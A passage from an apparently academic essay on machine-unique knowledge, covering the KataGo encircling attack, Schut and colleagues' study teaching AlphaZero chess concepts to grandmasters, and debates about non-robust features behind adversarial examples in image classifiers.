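The experiment provides less evidence about whether machines know things that people cannot easily conceive. Accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea, and participants only had to realise that it applied. The machines found it after training on 1,000 networks, while people in the first generation practised on six. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the difficulty carefully. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and could not pass on long, exact sequences of moves. In a simulation, machines produced a lasting benefit only when a strategy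 was hard to discover but reasonably easy to teach, and when learners copied the best performer. The 9 in 15 result therefore comes from a favourable case and is not a general survival rate for machine discoveries.

### The encircling attack

Superhuman Go programs also lack knowledge that ordinary players have. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to exploit the mistakes of a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search visits to positions per move. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

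For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. This also matters for the studies of human play, which use KataGo to evaluate moves. Its mistakes about rings probably make little difference to the first 60 moves of professional games, but its estimates can still be wrong.

People can carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have used the attack against several other leading programs.

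The human knowledge here is elementary. A ring of stones is a group like any other, and it dies if it runs out of adjacent empty points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that amateurs easily learn to recognise these shapes and that the best programs fail to represent them. This is a clear case of human-only knowledge (H−M), though "fail to represent" may be too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, with a completed ring in only one of them. The activations diverged sharply in a few parts of layer 26, so the network may register something about the ring but fail to use it correctly.

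Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before a machine found it. A person then learned the attack from game records well enough to win new games against different programs. The idea that KataGo misjudges rings is therefore a better candidate than move 37 for machine-unique knowledge that people later acquired, even though people already knew the rule about captured groups.

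KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against an updated network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, in KataGo's network of May 2024 | Lost 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits per move |
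| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Lost 81 percent at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096; another adversary won 42 percent at 65,536 |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | Lost 78 percent at 65,536 visits |

The third result suggests that the usual network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never be punished for its own misjudgement. The defences made attacks harder to mount, and the trained programs beat nearly every version of the attack they had already faced. But small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human defender, defeated them again. These results cover networks up to May 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

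## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The evidence from Go comes mostly from moves and game records, which do not show what inside AlphaGo led to move 37. In chess, Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero's network for concepts that human games seem to lack, filtered the results, and tried to teach some of those that remained to four of the world's best players. They called the work an "important first milestone" in their October 2023 preprint, but wrote in the version published in *PNAS* in March 2025 that the results with people "should only be seen as a proof of concept".

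### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network has a main body of 19 blocks, then splits into two branches. One proposes moves and the other estimates who will win. The last block of the main body, layer 19, represents a chess position as 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already used linear probes to recover many human concepts from the network. It also tracked the concepts through training, and many became predictable from the activations around the time AlphaZero's opening play was developing fastest. A second method split the activations into recurring parts without using human labels, and several of those parts also made sense to people.

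Players had meanwhile studied AlphaZero's games by hand. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described its tendency to advance pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that such work still relies on human concepts to interpret the machine. They add that the earlier probing left out AlphaZero's search and covered single positions instead of plans.

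### Searching for candidate concepts

To find unfamiliar ideas, Schut and colleagues started with positions that were difficult for AlphaZero until late in its training. They had it play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings, then kept the 3,974 positions in which the final version and a slightly earlier one chose different moves.

The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. By the usual formula, the stronger one would score about 61 points in 100 games against the weaker, although the preprint gives 68. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which retells the study, both versions were already stronger than any human. This makes it more likely that the difference between them lies outside human knowledge, but a strong program can also be late to learn something people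 know, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produced the line of play it chose and several that it rejected. Schut and colleagues used only rejected lines that were clearly worse. The estimated outcome had to be at least 0.20 lower, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, or the search had to have visited the line noticeably less often. They assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because some concept was more strongly present there. To find the concept, they looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

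minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every step t and every branching point j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list after t moves of a worse line that branches off at step j. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every step. The lines were five or ten moves deep, counting both players' moves. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries pushes most of them to zero, which is meant to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece.

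As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero, because both sides of each inequality are then zero and the sum is as small as it can be. The actual computation must have excluded this, perhaps by requiring the chosen line to score higher by some fixed margin. A more serious worry is that v might only indicate that a position is promising. AlphaZero chose the line because its estimated result was better, so a general signal that a position is good could satisfy the same conditions without representing a specific idea.

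Tests on human concepts give some reason to trust the method. The researchers found vectors for concepts that people had already labelled, then checked whether the inequalities held for positions not used to find the vectors. In layer 19, the inequalities held 99 percent of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92 percent for strategic themes such as control of an open file, and 76 percent for the features that Stockfish, another chess engine, uses to evaluate positions.

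They also tested whether AlphaZero uses such vectors. When they pushed its activations slightly in the direction of a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, and the most accurate vectors helped most. This kind of intervention distinguishes a vector the network uses from one that is merely present in it. However, the test required puzzles that people had sorted by theme, and no such puzzles exist for a concept that nobody has named. For the new concepts, the researchers relied on teaching instead.

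### Teaching an earlier version of AlphaZero

Many candidate vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed these by testing whether another network could learn each concept from examples and use it in new positions.

The researchers first collected prototypes, which are positions from AlphaZero's games in which the same vector favoured the chosen line over a worse one, and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

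A student could improve simply because its teacher is stronger, so the researchers trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student that studied a concept's prototypes improved much more on test positions for that concept. It had not seen those positions before, so it can't have memorised the answers. For the concepts the researchers plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

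The student taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have been better training material for chess in general, in which case only part of the gain would come from learning the particular concept.

This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it is not the share that could not be taught. Many candidates seem to have dropped out because no suitable copy of AlphaZero had learned little enough about them to serve as the student. If so, the filter removed many ideas that AlphaZero had learned early, along with any that its earlier copies could not learn.

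Passing the filter is also weak evidence that a concept is new to people or that they can learn it. In the published examples, the student had completed only 16,000 training steps, while the version 75 points weaker than the final one had completed 512,000. A grandmaster may well know things that such a student does not. The student also had the same design as its teacher, so it might easily learn a concept that no human could.

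### Measuring novelty against human games

To estimate what people know, the researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. They treat this count, called the rank, as a rough indication of how many concepts the games contain.

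| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, end of the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20, outcome branch | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21, outcome branch | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, move branch | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had 412 more directions in layer 19 and 227 more in layer 23, so the researchers looked for new concepts in those two layers.

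The extra directions could simply mean that AlphaZero reaches a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reject this explanation because the human games had a slightly higher rank at the input. That is weak evidence, because the input rank was probably close to its maximum for both sets. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 736 possible combinations, excluding squares where pawns can never stand. A rank near 730 may show little more than that nearly every piece appeared on nearly every square. We can't tell from it whether one set combined the pieces in more varied ways.

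A difference in rank also doesn't identify any particular concept as new, so each vector received a novelty score. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the human games, h₁, h₂ and so on, and another from AlphaZero's, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

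The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries, and β and γ are the numbers that make each reconstruction as close as possible. The score is the reconstruction error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's.

Suppose a layer has only three units and a concept vector is (2, 1, 3). Let the first two human directions be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let AlphaZero's first two be (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

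- With one direction each, the human side can rebuild only (2, 0, 0), which leaves an error of 1² + 3² = 10. AlphaZero's side rebuilds (0, 0, 3), which leaves 2² + 1² = 5. The score is 5.
- With two directions each, the human side rebuilds (2, 1, 0) and leaves an error of 9. AlphaZero's side rebuilds (2, 0, 3) and leaves 1. The score is 8.

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions left the smaller error for every k they tried, so this one would pass. The vector (2, 3, 1) would fail because its scores, 10 − 13 = −3 and 1 − 9 = −8, are both negative.

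As written, the published formula takes its basic directions from the wrong matrix. The researchers describe a table with one row for each position and one column for each activation, which they factor into three matrices, U, Σ and Vᵀ. They name the columns of U as the basic directions, but each of those columns has 17,184 entries, one for each position, while a concept vector has 16,384, one for each activation. The columns of V have the right length, so the researchers either meant V or transposed the table in their code. The preprint and the thesis contain the same error. It probably did not affect the results, because the subtraction would be impossible with vectors of different lengths.

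The novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty test is not very demanding. A concept passes if AlphaZero's games account for it even slightly better than human games do, so human games might still account for nearly all of it. The comparison also favours AlphaZero because the vectors came from positions in its games, so a familiar idea extracted from the same positions might also pass. Researchers could check this by extracting familiar concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's games and seeing how often they pass.

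### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four participants, named in the preprint's acknowledgements, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All hold or have held a world championship title. The researchers did not reveal which results or comments belonged to which player.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing. The study had three phases:

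1. The players spent two hours choosing moves in the first set of puzzles and writing down their thoughts.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players worked at home. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They had removed positions with known solutions, such as those in endgame tables, and positions where AlphaZero's evaluation seemed unreliable.

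An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed that the reasoning was wrong. The published scores are:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

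The last row has a small inconsistency. The published table gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 of 16, and the preprint and thesis both give that score as 44 percent. In total, the group went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51, or 24 of 52 if the final puzzle counts, which is a little under half either way.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

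One player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe it as improving the placement of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's pieces, often by exploiting a small weakness.

In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6.

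That difference matters several moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual values, White trades 9 points of material for 6. White has the better position if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7. The researchers acknowledge that players have long used bishops to provoke weak pawn moves, but they consider the long-term queen sacrifice potentially new. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

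In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance near its own king. Players normally avoid such advances because they expose the king, but this one gained space and opened the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster had suggested advancing a pawn on the other side of the board, and called AlphaZero's plan "not natural".

After the teaching phase, the same grandmaster found two of AlphaZero's moves in new positions. One tied a black rook to defending a pawn before White began to play on the other side of the board. The other prevented an important pawn advance and made a bishop and a rook more active.

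These moves all seem sensible, but it isn't obvious that they express one idea, and Schut and colleagues admit that the common element may not be clear. To learn more, they mapped links between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones, based on which tend to occur in the same positions. This concept's strongest links were to space and recapturing pieces. But the map contained 29 percent of all possible links, so a link alone is not very informative. In a further test, a student network that was taught one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, which suggests that the links have some meaning.

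Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the teaching phase, a grandmaster solved one of its puzzles by finding a pawn advance in front of White's king, but missed AlphaZero's follow-up with the queen. After the teaching phase, the same player got a different puzzle wrong. In that puzzle, AlphaZero pushed a pawn up the edge of the board without trying to win back its lost material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that holds on to the extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn.

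The researchers conclude that the player did not learn this concept, and suggest that people give more priority to king safety or need more examples. That could be true, but the second puzzle may have been harder. A difference in difficulty could also explain the successful case, where the evidence is an improvement of two puzzles.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

All four players improved. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

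That standard error appears to be too small. With eight increases, three ties and two decreases that add up to 11 extra puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is some evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figure would be. A simpler test that counts only the direction of change, eight up and two down, gives a p-value of about 0.11. Neither calculation accounts for each player contributing several concepts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

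Even if the improvement is real, the players might not have learned the specific concepts. The published paper acknowledges that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. This is more likely because the researchers selected positions in which an earlier, already superhuman version of AlphaZero chose a different move, so the answer was often not the first move that came to mind. A player who realised this could do better by distrusting obvious moves.

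Schut and colleagues reply that top players already search for unusual ideas and should be less easily influenced than weaker ones. Schut states the limitation more directly in her thesis, where she says the study had no baseline for improvement on a concept the player had not studied. She adds that learning to look for the patterns an engine would consider would also be useful. That skill would be useful, but learning it would be a different result from learning a particular piece of machine-unique knowledge.

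The researchers could have added this control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could have studied two concepts and been tested on four, so that scores on the two unstudied concepts showed the effect of general practice. The researchers had made a similar comparison when they taught the student network. Because they made none for people, the study also does not meet the test for ultra-strong learning.

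### When AlphaZero's move is the right answer

A player who disagreed with AlphaZero was marked wrong, even if the disagreement was reasonable. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster wrote that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also guaranteed at least a draw while giving a human opponent a chance to make a mistake.

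Both were right, but about different tasks. Schut and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so it has no reason to prefer a draw that is difficult for the other side. It also has no reason to win quickly, as a person with limited time and energy does. In another endgame, several moves were about equally good, and the researchers count that puzzle as a failure of their selection method. They had not required the best move to be much better than the alternatives, because this would have left mostly short tactical puzzles.

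The improvement in scores measures closer agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as better chess. An imperfect answer key would not by itself make scores rise between phases, because the same scoring rule applied before and after. The rule could also hide learning, since players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a mistake. Another strong engine could estimate how much each player's moves improved, whether or not they matched AlphaZero's.

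Some of AlphaZero's choices also depend on its ability to calculate. In one puzzle, it moved its queen to a corner to make the queen more active. The move was safe only because White had a precise answer to Black's attack, and the grandmaster said they would worry about keeping the queens on the board. A person could understand the purpose of this move and still be right to avoid it in a real game. In that case, computing power would account for at least part of AlphaZero's advantage.

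### What grandmasters already knew

The novelty test estimates human knowledge from how AlphaZero's network responds to human games. If people have a concept that AlphaZero does not represent, the estimate will miss it. More importantly for machine-unique knowledge, games record only the moves people played, not everything they understood. A grandmaster may know about a queen sacrifice like AlphaZero's but rarely get the chance to play it, or reject it as too risky. The sample of 17,184 positions is also a tiny fraction of recorded chess, so it could by chance contain no examples of an idea that is rare in human play.

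The grandmasters' own results are a better test of what people know. They solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, which suggests that many of the solutions were within their reach. This does not prove that they already had the concepts, because they could have found some moves by calculation.

The grandmasters' comments were mixed on whether AlphaZero's ideas were new to human players. They called some of the ideas "something new" and found certain solutions hard to spot even after seeing them. In one puzzle, a player wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack that would only have led to a draw, while AlphaZero strengthened its position with a small pawn move. The player was impressed by how positional the move was, yet judged it "technically strong but again within" a human perspective.

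Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against normal chess principles. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to material than human players do, and it switches more readily between sides of the board. In one position, most players would continue attacking the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away and began regrouping its pieces on the other side, which was the only way to keep its advantage. Chess players know how to regroup pieces, but they may not recognize when to give up a promising attack to do it.

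This still counts as machine-unique knowledge under the researchers' broad definition, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that AlphaZero has concepts containing no ideas people already have. The study might have missed such concepts, if they exist, because the researchers searched only for directions and assumed that a single concept explains each plan. They also taught only through examples, so a player who failed to improve might have needed a better explanation.

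### Repeating the study

Other researchers cannot rerun the whole study, because AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind and the players' individual answers are private. But they can test other strong players on the puzzles Schut and colleagues published, with a proper control. They could also apply the search method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design that still competes at the highest level.

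A new search would have to deal with concepts that often occur together, a problem Schut examines elsewhere in her thesis. She made artificial images of coloured shapes and varied how often red and triangles appeared together. The more often they did, the more alike their concept vectors became, and the vector for red could seem relevant to a class defined by striped triangles. Those vectors came from the older TCAV method, but AlphaZero's could mix related ideas in a similar way, which might be why the puzzles for one concept sometimes appear to have little in common.

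The published paper calls for a larger study and suggests giving players more time. It also proposes letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. In the original study, players could see that AlphaZero chose a different move but could not play out their own to see what was wrong with it.

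## Image patterns that machines use and people cannot see

Image classifiers are networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Some of the patterns they use are invisible to people but still help predict the right category for new pictures. AlphaZero's ideas were difficult to put into words, but players could see its moves. Without anything comparable to look at, it is less clear whether an image classifier knows something or has only found a signal that happens to work.

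Researchers came across these patterns through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people notice no difference, although a classifier now puts them in another category. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda and then labelled the altered version a gibbon. To make such a picture, an attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score for the wrong category, then slightly changes many pixels in the directions that raise it. Other networks often misclassify the altered picture too, including ones with a different design and different training pictures. That is difficult to explain if each network has merely picked up its own random noise.

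### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples arise partly from the pictures themselves. A classifier is trained only for accuracy, so it uses any signal that helps, whether or not people can see it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of furriness. In the simplest case there are two categories, and the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. They scale f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

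E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over all pictures. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is an alteration from a permitted set, and the minimum picks the most harmful one for each picture. In words, the feature still points to the right category on average after the worst permitted alteration.

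Suppose a set of pictures has equal numbers of cats, labeled +1, and dogs, labeled −1. If a measure of ear shape gives +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, its usefulness is 1. If the permitted alterations can move this measure by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.9. A faint texture also gives +1 or −1, and it matches the label in 90 percent of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the alterations can move it by 2, its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the texture points to the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

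The definition does not mention people, but it implies that they do not recognise the animal by any feature that an alteration nobody notices can reverse.

### Training a network on wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify ordinary pictures.

1. The researchers trained a classifier in the normal way on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target category. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs might get the target "cat".
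3. They altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target category.
4. They relabelled the picture with that category. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures only.
6. They tested this network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into a few broad categories. The new networks classified the following shares of the test pictures correctly:

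| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10. A person who studied the pictures with random targets would do no better, because the labels would have almost nothing to do with what they could see. Under the fixed rule they would do worse, because they would learn to call dogs cats and get nearly every test picture wrong.

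Only the alterations could link the label "cat" to real cats. If they had exploited a quirk of the first classifier that had nothing to do with cats, the new network would have learned the quirk and failed on ordinary pictures. It did fairly well on them, so ordinary pictures of cats must already contain some of the pattern that the alterations added.

The researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness in the version with random targets. Altering an image towards "cat" could also make a visible feature, such as ear shape, very slightly more catlike. Random labels leave visible features otherwise unrelated to the categories, so the network could learn something from even this small change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that this can happen, but point out that the fixed rule controls for it. Under that rule, the visible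 features are strongly associated with the wrong category, and a slight change cannot reverse the association. The 43.7 percent result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 percent result, although it is lower.

These patterns also come close to meeting Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, because a second network learned them from the first and then performed better. However, the experiment transferred many patterns together instead of a minimal unit, and people learned nothing from it about which patterns a classifier uses to identify a cat.

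### Flaws in one network, or patterns in the data?

Some adversarial examples merely exploit flaws in a network. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, but from different random starting points. They counted an alteration as a bug in the original network if it hardly changed the outputs of the other four. On CIFAR-10, many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features that the networks shared.

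When pictures were flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured a little, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, while 85.7 percent of those made specifically not to fool other networks went back to the correct label. This difference supports the distinction between the two kinds, but networks with the same design and training data could also share a flaw, so agreement between them does not prove that a pattern has anything to do with cats.

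Another critic, Eric Wallace, argued that the second network learns indirectly from the first, which was trained on correct labels and whose alterations to the pictures carry some of what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is what they claim, because the first network could only pass on non-robust features that work on new pictures this way. They also found that networks of other designs could learn from the relabelled set. Their reply seems right, and the objection does little to weaken the idea that the patterns are predictive. It even supports the case for machine-unique knowledge, since it describes a machine passing on something it had learned.

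Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature can be useful to one training method and worthless to others. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures, which alters a picture until the classifier's internal activations resemble those for a different picture. They trained networks on the altered pictures with labels and by three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on pictures made to carry robust features reached, under every method, at least 79 percent of the accuracy that the same method achieves with ordinary pictures. For non-robust features, the lowest figure was 31 percent.

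Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts and not really useful. There is good evidence that they are shortcuts. The claim that they aren't really useful depends on a strict definition, in which a useful feature must help under every training method. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from a classifier trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that the features were most useful for training with labels. A feature that only helps to tell cats from dogs could still be a real difference between them.

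A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, which together make the network strongly detect another feature that isn't there. Among small artificial networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units, those that packed features more densely were generally easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples made the networks pack features less densely. For a real image classifier, the researchers could test only the effect of such training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

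Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the relabelling result, because the alterations would contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. If so, some of what the second network learned could be faint traces of familiar features such as fur and whiskers. The patterns would be invisible because they are weak and mixed together, and they might contain much less machine-unique knowledge than they seem to.

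The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small artificial network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had made the weak features thirty times fainter, so the result provides little evidence about real pictures.

### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some non-robust features may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts are regular, repeatable patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself has not changed. Someone who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will draw a false conclusion about the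 horn, but a weather forecaster who understands it can use it to measure how fast a storm is moving.

If a network's way of processing pictures creates patterns that people cannot see, those patterns could help predict which pictures show cats and still mislead anyone who takes them for properties of cats. Buckner thinks people should understand where the patterns come from before discarding or trusting them. He also allows that some could be real patterns that human senses miss. For example, many animals can see differences in a bird's feathers that people cannot, because they have four types of colour receptor and most people have three.

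To tell artefacts from other patterns, Buckner recommends applying many different methods to the same data, because a pattern that many methods find is less likely to be a product of any one of them. The patterns carry over between several network designs, but Li and colleagues found that they are much less useful under other training methods. Some may therefore be artefacts of training with labels, though nobody has used this approach to trace a particular pattern to its origin.

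### What people can guess

People may be able to see some of what classifiers respond to. Buckner describes an experiment in which the psychologists Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images made by various methods. Participants picked from a list the label they thought a computer had given each image, and their accuracy was well above chance. Another team altered pictures in ways that fooled people who saw them only briefly.

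People's ability to guess a machine's label for adversarial images does not show that they can see the patterns in the relabelling experiment. Some adversarial images are meaningless shapes or pictures with a conspicuous patch, which have features people can easily see. A person may notice that a jumble of stripes looks a bit like a school bus but be unable to find anything catlike in a nearly unchanged photograph of a dog. Guessing a machine's label is also easier than learning the pattern well enough to classify new pictures with it, as the second network did.

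### Prediction outside the original data

Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that no explanation of adversarial examples was widely accepted, and Crawford and colleagues suspect that bugs and features lie on a continuum. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that networks use concepts "not obvious to humans". This is weaker than the claim that the gap will never close, which adversarial examples can also be used to support.

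In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five collections of small medical images. A network trained on the relabelled pictures scored 59 percent on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11 percent, and 82 percent on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50 percent.

They then tested the networks on versions of the same images with added noise, blurring or other damage. The accuracy of the networks that had learned only non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on every collection except the chest X-rays. They also compared a normally trained network with one that relies mostly on robust features because it was trained to resist adversarial alterations. On the original tissue slides, the normal network was 89 percent accurate and the resistant one 76 percent.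 On the damaged slides, their accuracy fell to 25 percent and 46 percent respectively.

This shows that the patterns are fragile, but they may still be real, since blurring an image could also remove a faint but genuine sign of disease. A test on clean images from another hospital would be better, and Mouton and colleagues say they would like to see one.

Invisible patterns may also cause mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the standard classifier was right on 5,002 of them, and only the robust one was right on 2,140. When fine detail was removed from those 2,140 pictures, the standard classifier got 31.8 percent of them right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detail had misled it. But they had selected only pictures it got wrong, so no change could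 lower its score. Some of the improvement may come from borderline cases, where many kinds of small change could alter the classifier's answer.

Adding the fine detail to other photographs transferred the wrong label only 0.17 percent of the time, so the detail's effect seems to depend on the rest of the picture. This makes it harder to describe any single pattern as knowledge that someone could learn and reuse.

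The relabelling experiment is also limited because its test pictures come from the same collection as its training pictures, so they were selected, cropped and compressed in similar ways. Suppose a hospital scans most of its cancer slides on one machine, which leaves a faint grid in the image. A classifier could use the grid to identify cancer in new slides, and a second network could learn to use it from the relabelled pictures. The experiment would succeed even though neither network had learned anything about tumours.

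If the supermarket's yoghurt pattern was a coincidence, it would fail as soon as the chain tried it on new weeks. But the grid would keep working until the hospital bought another scanner. If nobody had noticed that the grid goes with cancer in that hospital's slides, this would be a small piece of machine-unique knowledge about those slides. To count as knowledge about cancer, a pattern would also have to predict correctly in slides from hospitals outside the training data.

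## Judges, mugshots and a pattern nobody had named

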